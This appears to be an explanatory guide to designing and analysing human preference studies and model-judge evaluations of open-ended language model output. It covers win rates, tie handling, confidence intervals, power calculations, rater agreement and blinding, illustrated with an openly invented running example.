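# Using human preference studies and model judges to show that a method improves open-ended output

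## What is being claimed, and what each kind of evidence can show

Open-ended output is text that can take many acceptable forms and has no answer key, such as a short story, a summary, an explanation of inflation for a ten-year-old, or advice on a quarrel with a landlord. Researchers keep proposing ways to improve the open-ended output of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A proposal might be a new prompt, a new training procedure, or a program that has the model revise its own drafts. To argue that a proposal works, researchers compare the proposed system, called the *method*, with another system, called the *baseline*. People read a sample of outputs from both systems and say which they prefer. Other language models then judge many more outputs, at a small fraction of the cost.

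### Why no answer key exists

A computer can't mark "Write a metaphor about time" the way it marks a sum or a multiple-choice test, because thousands of answers would do. Requests like this are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used a model to sort 37,426 short English queries that people had typed into a chatbot. The model classed 26,070 as having several valid answers and 8,817 as having only one. Creative writing made up 58% of the open-ended queries, and almost a quarter asked for an explanation of a concept.

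Researchers long fell back on similarity scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer, but a good story may share almost nothing with the reference. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave this weakness as one reason for measuring preferences instead. It also pointed out that standard knowledge tests could barely distinguish chat-tuned models from the base models they were built on, although users strongly preferred the chat-tuned ones.

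Open-ended output has no answer key, so a person or a model has to assess it. In a *human preference study*, people compare two systems' outputs on the same prompts without knowing which system wrote which. A *model judge* is a language model that receives outputs and an instruction, and returns either a choice between two texts (*pairwise judging*) or a score for one text (*pointwise judging*). The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that developers also use judges' verdicts as the reward signal in training and to filter machine-written training data.

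A human study directly measures what most quality claims are about, which is what people prefer. But each verdict costs money and takes time to read for, so the sample is small and the result could vary considerably from one sample to another. A model judge can compare outputs for every prompt in an afternoon, but its verdicts measure which text that judge picks under that particular instruction. Collecting more of them can't establish whether people would pick the same text.

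### The parts of a quality claim

No one can check the claim "our method improves quality" without knowing whose preferences count, which prompts the claim covers, what baseline the method is compared with, and how large an improvement is claimed.

Whether readers prefer a model's output can depend on which readers are recruited. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and three commercial language models for short excerpts in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers compared the excerpts blind. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human text on writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (a value under 1 favours the human writer, a value over 1 the model).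 The general readers preferred the machine text, with an odds ratio of 1.82. After the researchers trained one of the models on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the machine text, with predicted win rates of 58% among the MFA-trained readers and 70% among the general readers.

Results also depend on the prompts. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an average win rate against other models of 60.6% on role-play prompts and 32.6% on reasoning prompts. A method that makes stories livelier may not improve tax advice, or may make it worse, and an average over both kinds of prompt hides this. A result applies only to the population of prompts from which the researcher drew the sample.

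The choice of baseline deserves more attention than it has received. Popular benchmarks compare every system with one fixed opponent, the anchor, and rank systems by their win rate against it. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the anchor on 750 prompts. With one of their judges, the correlation between the resulting ranking and a ranking from human votes (where 1 would mean the same order) ranged from 0.32 to 0.58, depending only on the anchor. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest model of the set. It beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts couldn't show which rivals were better than others.

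Win rates against different opponents can't be combined to predict exactly how two models will compare. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If win rates were consistent, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. That four-point difference is small, but a method's whole advantage may be no larger. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against using an anchor model when a natural baseline exists. For a new method, that baseline is usually the same model without the method.

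The claim also needs a margin, because "better" alone could mean an advantage of 2 points or 20, and a reader who has to pay for the method will want to know which. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected 53 published improvements in win rate and found a median gain of 7.0 percentage points. With a single judge and a benchmark of the usual length, Anand's own set-up could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and about 70% of the published gains were smaller than that. Anand measured this threshold with one baseline and four judges, so it applies only roughly to other people's experiments.

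A complete claim might be that, on everyday advice questions in English, college-educated adults prefer the method's answers to those of the same model without it in at least 55% of comparisons. This claim is worth testing because it could turn out to be wrong.

### Same prompts, hidden labels, fixed outputs

If the method answers a request for a birthday greeting and the baseline answers a request for a sonnet about tax law, the comparison mostly measures how much harder one prompt is than the other. In a *paired comparison*, both systems answer the same prompt and the assessor compares the two answers, so neither system gets an easier prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends pairing because noise that both outputs share cancels when the analyst looks at the difference between them.

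*Blinding* means hiding which system wrote which text. The evidence on how much labels sway people is mixed. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice under labels that did not always match its source. Whoever wrote it, advice averaged 3.91 for quality with a human label and 3.60 with an AI label, even though the same raters scored the machine-written advice higher overall. But *Know Your Author* (2026), a *preregistered* study of short fiction (its hypotheses and analysis were filed publicly before data collection), found no reliable effect. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with none, differences that could easily arise by chance.

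Model judges need blinding at least as much as human readers do. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports that 14 models choosing between literary passages picked the AI-written ones 25.8 percentage points more often when labels falsely named a human author than when the labels were correct. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges scored the same material 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when a label attributed it to them than when a label attributed it to another source. Removing the labels takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing even though the results on human readers are mixed.

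Even when labels are hidden, style can reveal which texts a machine wrote. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, detection software recognised 97% of the prompted machine texts, and the MFA-trained readers were less likely to choose texts with high detection scores. It is hard to tell whether those readers recognised machine writing or simply disliked clichés. This matters little if the claim is about the text as people will read it, because the style is part of the product.

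The set of outputs and the main measure must be fixed before judging starts. Language models rarely write the same answer twice, so a researcher who regenerates weak answers after seeing the verdicts is selecting for a good result, perhaps without meaning to. People and model judges must also see identical texts for their verdicts to be comparable. The main measure should consist of one question, one win rate and one rule for ties. If a researcher tests ten independent measures of a method that has no effect, each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out "significant" is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Researchers can still report other measures if they present them as secondary.

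*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper on a system that writes and revises personalised content, follows most of this advice. It fixed the judge's prompt before the experiment, hid the labels and shuffled the order of the outputs. Many papers don't report whether they took these steps. Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that report a judged comparison of systems, and found that about 16% controlled the order in which the judge saw the outputs.

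### Win rates, intervals and power

The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the assessor prefers the method's output. It is hard to interpret unless the author states how ties were counted. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the method wins 50, loses 30 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues do, gives 60%. Dropping the ties gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Counting each tie as a failure to win gives 50%, which shows no advantage.

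The *preference margin* is the win rate minus one half, so a win rate of 60% is a margin of 10 percentage points. Papers also report two other quantities in points. One is the gap between the method's win rate and the baseline's. If ties count as half, a method that wins 60% leaves the baseline with 40%, a gap of 20 points, which is twice the margin. The other is the difference between two systems' separate win rates, such as 34.5% on a benchmark for one system and 31.8% for an older one. The gains that Anand collected are of this second kind, and the two systems may never have been compared directly.

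Any win rate from a sample will differ somewhat from the one a researcher would get with unlimited prompts and readers. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated studies. For a win rate p from n independent comparisons without ties, a good approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 240 wins in 400 comparisons, p is 0.60, the square root is about 0.0245, and the interval runs from about 55% to 65%. It excludes 50%, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the lead. The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the assessors all favor long answers, the win rate will be biased, but the interval will be just as narrow.

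*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Detecting a small advantage takes a large study. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% requires 617 comparisons that do not end in ties. A study with low power that finds no difference shows very little, and it does not justify claiming that the two systems are equally good.

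### Reliability, validity and Cohen's kappa

*Reliability* is how consistent a measurement is when repeated. *Validity* is how well it captures the intended quality. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error threatens reliability and systematic error threatens validity. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable but not valid. The judge in *Aegix Pulse* was a little like that. Its ratings were fairly stable across three assessments of each output, but the effects it measured did not always go in the same direction as those human reviewers found on the subset they read.

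Researchers usually test a judge's validity by measuring its agreement with people. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this test inherits any flaws in the human verdicts. Their example is "fluency" in SummEval, a widely used set of human-rated summaries. The original raters scored the quality of individual sentences from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries. Later researchers asked model judges to rate fluency using other definitions, or none, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100, and correlated the results with the original ratings. A high correlation shows that the two sets of ratings move together, but not what either one measures. The objection has less force when the claim is only about which text people prefer, because the human verdict is then what the claim is about, but it applies fully to claims about "quality".

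The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two assessors give the same verdict. The trouble is that two people tossing coins agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each assessor kept their own overall proportions but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

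Suppose two readers compare the same 80 pairs. Both choose the method in 48 pairs and both choose the baseline in 12, so they agree on 60, and the observed agreement pₒ is 0.75. The first reader chose the method in 60 pairs (75%) and the second in 56 (70%). By chance they would both choose the method in 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the pairs and both choose the baseline in 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so the chance agreement pₑ is 0.60. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375. It is much lower than pₒ because both readers usually chose the method, so most of their agreement would be expected by chance.

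### How model judging began

The practice took its present form in 2023, with a paper by Zheng and colleagues. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. They also built Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors asked two anonymous models the same question and voted for the better reply, which gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. For MT-Bench, 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared answers from six models and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers then had GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, judge the same answers.

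With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%. The paper summarised this as over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans, and that summary became the standard justification for using a model judge. With ties included, agreement on the first question of each pair was much lower, at 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Random verdicts would give 33%.

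Model judges agree with people less often when the answers are close in quality, and a method and its baseline are usually closely matched. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared six models, ranging from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that model judges' ratings tracked human ratings less well where people thought the answers were about equally good.

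Newer judges have not agreed with people much more often than older ones. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and the best reached about 85% agreement, with a kappa of roughly 0.5. The most likely reason is that people agree with each other no more than that on these questions, so a better judge has little room to score higher.

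Most of the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.5 seems to come from ties. Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to chance agreement, but that cannot explain all of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, pₑ would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. However, their 85% leaves out the pairs that people called ties. The 66% from 2023 includes ties and gives (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49, almost exactly the modern value. Anyone who quotes "over 80%" should add that it describes pairs on which the human assessor had a clear favourite.

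### The running example

The following example is invented and applies throughout. A method and a baseline each answer the same 600 prompts, which gives 600 pairs of outputs. People compare 100 of these pairs, drawn at random, without knowing which system wrote which answer. A model judge compares all 600. There are no ties.

| Who compared | Pairs | Method preferred | Win rate | Preference margin |
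|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | random 100 | 58 | 58% | 8 points |
| Model judge | the same 100 | 67 | 67% | 17 points |
| Model judge | all 600 | 396 | 66% | 16 points |

The researchers would like to write that people prefer the method's answers on prompts like these, and to say by how much.

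## Designing the human preference study and deciding its size

Before collecting their 100 human verdicts, the researchers in the running example had to choose readers, word a question and decide how many people would read each pair. Those decisions determine what the win rate means, and the number of comparisons determines how small an advantage the study can detect. For two closely matched systems, 100 comparisons are usually too few.

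### Who should read the outputs

The readers a study needs depend on its claim. To test a claim about what people want from an advice service, it needs people who would use one. To test a claim about the craft of a short story, it needs trained writers or editors. Many studies settle for crowd workers, who do short paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers can reasonably stand in for the general public on short everyday texts, but they are poor substitutes for specialists.

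Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert and lay readers gave opposite verdicts on the same excerpts, and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) measured such a gap. When models wrote from a prompt alone, expert judges preferred the human writer's text in 82.7% of comparisons on writing quality, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay judges did. When the models were fine-tuned on an author's books, the gap shrank to 6.7 points, possibly because the training removed the clichés and ornate phrasing that experts had noticed. The choice of readers can therefore change a study's result a lot or very little, depending on the texts.

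Some tasks are too demanding for crowd workers. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), researchers spent almost £800 on human annotation. They screened participants, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing a deliberately easy attention check, but only 24% of the workers passed. The researchers concluded that crowd workers are unsuited to tasks with long inputs and subjective judgments. This was only one task and one budget, but anyone planning to ask crowd workers to compare two 2,000-word stories should run a pilot first.

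Researchers should describe the group they choose in the paper and store each person's verdicts under an anonymous identifier. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of how much results depend on the group of annotators, could not use two of the four datasets it examined because their creators had discarded the annotators' identities.

### What to ask

A single overall question, such as "Which answer would you rather have received?", lets readers weigh accuracy, tone and length as they would in ordinary life. Specific questions help explain the preference, but their answers can differ. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers clearly preferred the prompted machine text on writing quality but showed no preference on how well it matched the author's style.

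The same thing happened in *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that builds furnished 3D interiors from written descriptions for training robots. Rooms have no answer key either, and most of the study's design carries over to text. Participants saw two rooms side by side and answered which looked more realistic and which better followed the description. One test compared the full system with a version that could not look at pictures of its own work. The full system won 61.5% of the comparisons on realism but only 53.2% on following the description, which chance could easily explain. If the study had asked only one of the two questions, it would have found either a clear benefit or none, depending on the question.

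An overall question is therefore the better main measure for a general claim about preference, with the specific questions as secondary measures. The researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. A forced choice picks up slight preferences but makes indifferent readers guess. A tie option avoids that guessing but lets tired readers skip the comparison. Pfaff and colleagues forced a choice on realism but allowed "Equal" when asking which room matched the description better. Anyone who clicked "Equal" then had to confirm that they could not tell.

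### Order, hidden identity and attention

Pfaff and colleagues hid the systems' names, randomised which room appeared on the left, and shuffled the order of the 15 pairs and of the two questions. No participant saw the same prompt twice. With the sides randomised, each system appears on the left about half the time, so a participant's habit of picking the left-hand option favours neither.

The habit still makes a preference harder to detect, as does any other kind of inattention. Suppose attentive readers prefer the method 60% of the time, but a fifth of all verdicts are random clicks. The measured win rate falls to 58%, and by the formula derived below, the study needs 411 comparisons to detect the lead instead of 263.

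Attention checks are meant to catch participants who click at random. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used a typical rule: each bundle of 30 posts contained three items that told the participant which label to select, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the three. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected preferences between model responses, attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and the team removed more than 350 annotators who failed multiple quality checks. Researchers should write the exclusion rule before they see any verdicts, because otherwise they can drop participants who disliked the method.

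These checks work less well on participants who hand the task to a language model. The models Gemma3 and o3-mini passed the check that three-quarters of the workers failed in *Real-World Summarization*. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed such checks for inattentive people, but AI agents can now follow instructions and submit forms by themselves. This is especially dangerous in a study that will later be used to test model judges, because if models cast some of the "human" votes, the judges will agree with the human sample for the wrong reason.

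It is uncertain how often participants submit answers written by a model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. 44 of those 100 had noticed answers written by a model. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a 13th. Prolific funded that study and built the detector. Both findings can be true, because many researchers could each have seen only a few bad responses. The choice of supplier also seems to matter a lot.

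A click on "left" leaves no text to inspect, so a preference study has to rely on other signs that a participant used AI. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed machine-written answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a signal. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI use in its instructions, blocked known browser agents and flagged participants who selected and copied the text. Asking participants for a one-sentence reason on a few pairs also gives researchers some text to inspect.

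### More prompts or more readers per prompt

Suppose the budget covers 300 verdicts. The researchers could collect one verdict on each of 300 prompts, or three on each of 100. The second plan estimates the win rate less precisely. If the method happens to write a poor answer to one prompt, all three readers will tend to judge against it, so the second and third verdicts partly repeat the first.

The *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 when votes on the same prompt are no more alike than votes on different prompts, and 1 when votes on the same prompt are always identical. With K votes on every prompt, the variance of the win rate is

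1 + (K − 1)ρ

times the variance from the same number of independent votes. If ρ is 0.3, three votes per prompt multiply the variance by 1.6, so the 300 votes carry as much information as about 188 independent ones. The factor is smallest at K = 1. For a fixed number of votes and an ample supply of prompts, one reader per prompt gives the most precise win rate.

Experiments on machine translation support this. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators and resampled them to simulate repeated studies. They then counted how often a second study reproduced the system rankings that the first had found significant. They recommend spending a fixed budget on rating each document once rather than rating half as many documents twice. They also recommend giving every rater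 an equal share of the work and having the same person rate all the outputs for one input, as a side-by-side comparison already does. They warn that the best balance between the number of documents and the ratings per document may differ outside translation.

The best balance between items and ratings per item can also depend on the measure. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a measure that counts wins worked better with more items and fewer ratings of each, while the average size of a model's error needed more ratings per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that favoured more raters per item. But the models in that line of work have to reproduce human ratings of a text, including how much people disagree about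 it, which a single rating can't show. A study that asks which of two outputs people prefer doesn't have that problem.

It is still useful to have two or three people read a random subset of the pairs, so that the researchers can report how much readers agree. Taking the majority vote on every pair is riskier, because it changes what the win rate measures. If each reader independently prefers the method with probability 60% on every prompt, the majority of three readers will prefer it 65% of the time, and the majority of five 68%. The writing-quality figures from *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* are majority votes, so they aren't directly comparable with win rates from single readers.

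Votes are also not independent when one person judges many pairs. A reader who dislikes bullet points will vote against a system that uses them every time. Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of such habits in a dataset where the same people rated batches of 20 social-media comments. When their simulation ignored who had given which rating, 500 ratings were enough for a significant result on most measures. When it kept each batch's raters together, it needed 1,000 on some measures and 2,500 on others. They tried only a few budgets, so these figures are rough. The remedy is to recruit many readers for a few pairs each and to use standard errors that allow for correlation within a reader, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did for 10,920 verdicts from 544 people.

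### How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons required depends on the margin the study needs to detect. Suppose n people each compare a different pair of outputs, with no ties. If the two systems are equally good, the method's observed win rate varies around 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5/√n. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the method's advantage is significant when its observed win rate exceeds 0.5 by more than 1.96 standard errors.

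Now suppose the true win rate is 0.5 + δ, where δ is the preference margin. The observed rate now varies around 0.5 + δ. It will clear the threshold 90% of the time if the threshold lies 1.28 standard errors below that value, because 90% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The margin must therefore span both distances:

δ = (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

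Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons.

| True win rate | Preference margin | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 3 points | 2,922 |
| 55% | 5 points | 1,052 |
| 58% | 8 points | 411 |
| 60% | 10 points | 263 |
| 65% | 15 points | 117 |
| 70% | 20 points | 66 |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' figure of 617 comparisons for a 55% win rate is lower because it matches 80% power and a one-sided test, which can detect only an advantage.

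The table gives the number of comparisons needed to show that the win rate differs from 50%. Showing that people prefer the method in *at least 55%* of comparisons takes more, because the whole confidence interval must then lie above 55%. If the true rate is 60%, that requires about 1,030 comparisons, compared with 263 to show that the method has a lead.

### What ties do to the estimate

If a share t of comparisons end in ties, counting each tie as half a win multiplies the margin among decisive votes by 1 − t. In the earlier example of 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the margin is 12.5 points without the ties and 10 points with them. The lead is no harder to detect with the smaller margin, because counting ties as half-wins also reduces the variance. Whether researchers drop ties or count them as half-wins, they need about 2.63/δ² decisive votes, where δ is the margin among those votes.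 With 20% ties, collecting 411 decisive votes takes about 514 comparisons. If the study didn't allow ties and the same indifferent readers chose at random, it would need about 642 comparisons.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) reports a less favorable result for counting ties as half a win. At the low end of the Chatbot Arena model pairs Lee examined, doing so cut the margin from 13.3 to 10.5 points and raised the stated requirement from 186 votes to 300. But that calculation applies a formula for votes without ties to the smaller margin, so it leaves out the reduction in variance from counting ties this way. At the tie rate those margins imply, about 21%, collecting 186 decisive votes would take about 235 comparisons.

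A tie may reflect an easy prompt rather than two equally good systems. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, examined three collections of arena votes in which 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. Lee, however, found a median tie rate of 11.4% among well-sampled pairs, rising to 21.1% among closely matched pairs. The analyses used different data and different measures of closeness, and neither settles whether closely matched systems tie more often. A researcher who sees many ties in a pilot should at least check whether the prompts are so easy that any competent model would do well on them.

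### How large margins are in practice

Lee mainly asked how often real comparisons are large enough to detect the margins observed. In one worked example, a model wins 56% of the votes in a 50-vote pilot. The margin over 50% is 0.06, so the full study needs 2.63/0.06², or about 731, votes. Lee takes 500 votes as the usual maximum for a pair of models on Chatbot Arena. A study of that size would miss a true 56% win rate about a quarter of the time, so a null result would be weak evidence that the model has no lead.

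The sample size calculated from the pilot is less certain than it looks. The pilot's 28 wins out of 50 give a 95% interval from about 42% to 69%. If the true win rate is 69%, fewer than 80 votes would be enough to detect the advantage, but if it is 50%, no number would be enough because there is no advantage to detect. Lee recommends pilots of 30 to 100 votes to screen out hopeless comparisons, and they can do that roughly. It is safer to base the final sample size on the smallest advantage that would matter to a user.

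Most heavily sampled pairs on Chatbot Arena were easy to tell apart. Among the 34 pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin was 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Lee attributes this to selection, since lopsided comparisons tended to attract more votes. But six of the 34 pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and the margin between a method and its baseline is usually that small.

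Some of the paper's stated vote requirements don't match its own formula. The introduction calls for at least 500 votes for margins of up to 10 points, but the formula gives 263 at exactly 10 points. The figure of about 500 corresponds to the median margin of the six close pairs, which was 7.2 points. The appendix's requirements for ties, images and computer code are about 25% above the formula's results and fit 95% power better than the stated 90%. For example, the paper gives 1,364 votes for close comparisons between code-writing models at a margin of 4.9 points, where the formula gives about 1,095. Close comparisons still take hundreds or thousands of votes, but the formula is a better guide for planning a study than the stated requirements.

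Lee tested whether a two-stage plan could reduce the number of votes needed. The researcher first collects a few votes on every type of prompt, then collects the rest on the types where preferences looked most lopsided. A vote's information grows with the square of the margin, so the plan helps when a few types of prompt hold most of the difference between the systems. When the difference is spread evenly, there is no reason to give any type extra votes, and the first stage wastes some. Lee proved that in this case no plan does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is.

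Replaying real votes gave similar results. The two-stage plan brought no average gain on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Even a larger gain would have come with a weaker claim about quality, because a win rate on specially selected prompts does not describe the population the researcher set out to study.

Choosing prompts by hand may also give clearer results, but the evidence is mixed. Lee argues that curated benchmarks such as MT-Bench produce larger margins because their prompts bring out consistent differences between models. At 100 votes, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, where the median was 9.3 standard errors from 50%, against 6.1 on Chatbot Arena. Yet in the paper's main summary, the median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Chatbot Arena. With only 15 pairs on MT-Bench and 34 on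 Chatbot Arena, these two medians are statistically indistinguishable. Lee also reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, but nearly every Chatbot Arena prompt had a single vote per pair, so that variation includes disagreement between readers.

If both systems handle birthday greetings equally well, leaving greetings out will enlarge the margin. But a test on hard, carefully chosen prompts is less realistic, and a win there may shrink or vanish on what users actually type. Lee advises using curated prompts to choose between versions on a small budget and broad prompts to support claims about deployment, and warns against using margins from curated prompts to plan studies with broad ones.

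### What 58 out of 100 supports

In the running example, people preferred the method in 58 of 100 comparisons. For samples of this size, the *Wilson interval* is more dependable than the simple plus-or-minus formula. It contains every possible true win rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible true rate. For 58 out of 100, it runs from about 48% to 67%. Arawjo warns against using *bootstrap* intervals, a popular alternative computed by resampling the data, for samples under 100. The accompanying software does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items.

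The interval includes 50%, and a two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the researchers can't yet claim that people prefer the method. They also can't claim that the systems are equal, because the data are consistent with true win rates from about 48% to 67%. If the true win rate is 58%, a study of 100 comparisons has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance.

To argue that the systems are equal, the researchers would have to say in advance how small a difference they consider negligible, then show that the confidence interval lies inside that range. If they chose 5 points either side of 50%, and the systems really were equal, they would need about 1,080 comparisons for 90% power.

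By the formula, detecting a true win rate of 58% requires about 411 labels. Adding 311 labels to the existing 100 and running the same test again would be a mistake, because two chances to reach the 5% level raise the risk of a false positive to about 9%. The researchers can instead draw a fresh sample of 411 from the 500 pairs that nobody has read. Pfaff and colleagues paid participants $12.50 for 15 pairs, and at that rate the new sample would cost about $340 before platform fees.

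### A study that stated its power

*SceneSmith* reports what its human study could and could not detect, which is unusual. The researchers recruited 210 people in the United States through Prolific and obtained complete data from 205, who gave 3,051 valid responses. Twelve testers had tried the interface beforehand and suggested improvements. The study made 14 comparisons between the full system and either a rival system or a version of itself with a component removed or replaced. Each participant judged 15 pairs spread over these comparisons, about one per comparison, so one person's habits could do little to distort any single result.

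Asking two questions about each of 14 comparisons gives 28 tests, so one or two could look significant by chance. The researchers therefore applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results they call significant. It ranks the p-values and sets a stricter threshold for the smallest ones.

The paper reports that the study had 95% power to detect win rates of 63% or more. The formula, adjusted to 95% power, gives a minimum of about 192 votes at that rate, and the study collected about 225 for each rival system on single rooms. The full system won an average of 92.2% of the realism comparisons against those rivals, so a much smaller study would have been enough.

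The effects of individual components were harder to assess. On realism, the full system had win rates of only 51.8% to 54.8% against versions without the critic (a model that reviews each draft), without memory or without specialised tools. Pfaff and colleagues write that these differences did not reach significance "with our study power" and that detecting effects of 53–55% would take 6 to 18 times as many comparisons, which agrees with the square law. They are less careful in saying that the version without the critic achieves "similar preference scores" at 70% lower cost. The interval for that comparison runs from 45.2% to 58.4%, so the critic could still raise the win rate as much as 8 points above 50%.

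## How far human preferences can be trusted

A larger sample would narrow the interval around the 58% in the running example, but three problems would remain. Readers disagree about the same pair of outputs. They may reward something other than quality, such as length or flattery. Different groups may also want different things, in which case a single win rate can fail to describe any of them well. Each problem can occur without the others and needs a different remedy.

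### What 71% agreement means for a single label

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, shows how often experienced people agree. Experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by human professionals on 220 tasks. They spent over an hour on average grading each comparison, so haste is unlikely to explain their disagreements. The blinding was imperfect because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

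Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. (The measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner.)

This agreement rate implies that a single label would differ from the majority view on about 18% of pairs, and the majority of three labels on about 8%. These estimates ignore ties and assume that each pair has a verdict most experts would give, and that each expert independently gives it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals the unrounded rate of 0.708 when q is about 0.82.

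The same 71% could also arise if experts were unanimous on 42% of pairs and evenly split on the other 58%. Extra labels on the split pairs would then only confirm the split, because there is no majority view. Telling these two cases apart takes at least four labels on the same pair, because two or three labels produce the same pattern of agreement in both cases.

A single label is weak evidence about which of two outputs is better, but a win rate can still be accurate because it averages over many pairs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal work at three intended levels of quality for 30 tasks, then collected 1,530 comparisons from practising attorneys. By their measure, individual judgments matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When they pooled the judgments on each task, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended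 one. Scoring the work against detailed checklists took attorneys from the same pool more than twice as long, and the correlation with the intended order was only 0.15.

Readers can show a clear overall preference even when their agreement is low. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers and only 0.08 among the general readers, yet the general readers clearly favoured the prompted machine text. If every reader chose the machine text 60% of the time, whatever the excerpt, the win rate would be 60% but kappa would be zero, because the readers would share a general preference without agreeing on which excerpts deserved it.

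High agreement can mislead too. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to mark phrases in fiction as original or ordinary. Agreement was 0.78 on a variant of kappa that treats both answers as equally likely by chance. But only 7% of the 8,618 ratings were "original", and those roughly 600 ratings covered 589 different phrases. The writers mostly agreed about which phrases were ordinary and seldom marked the same phrase as original.

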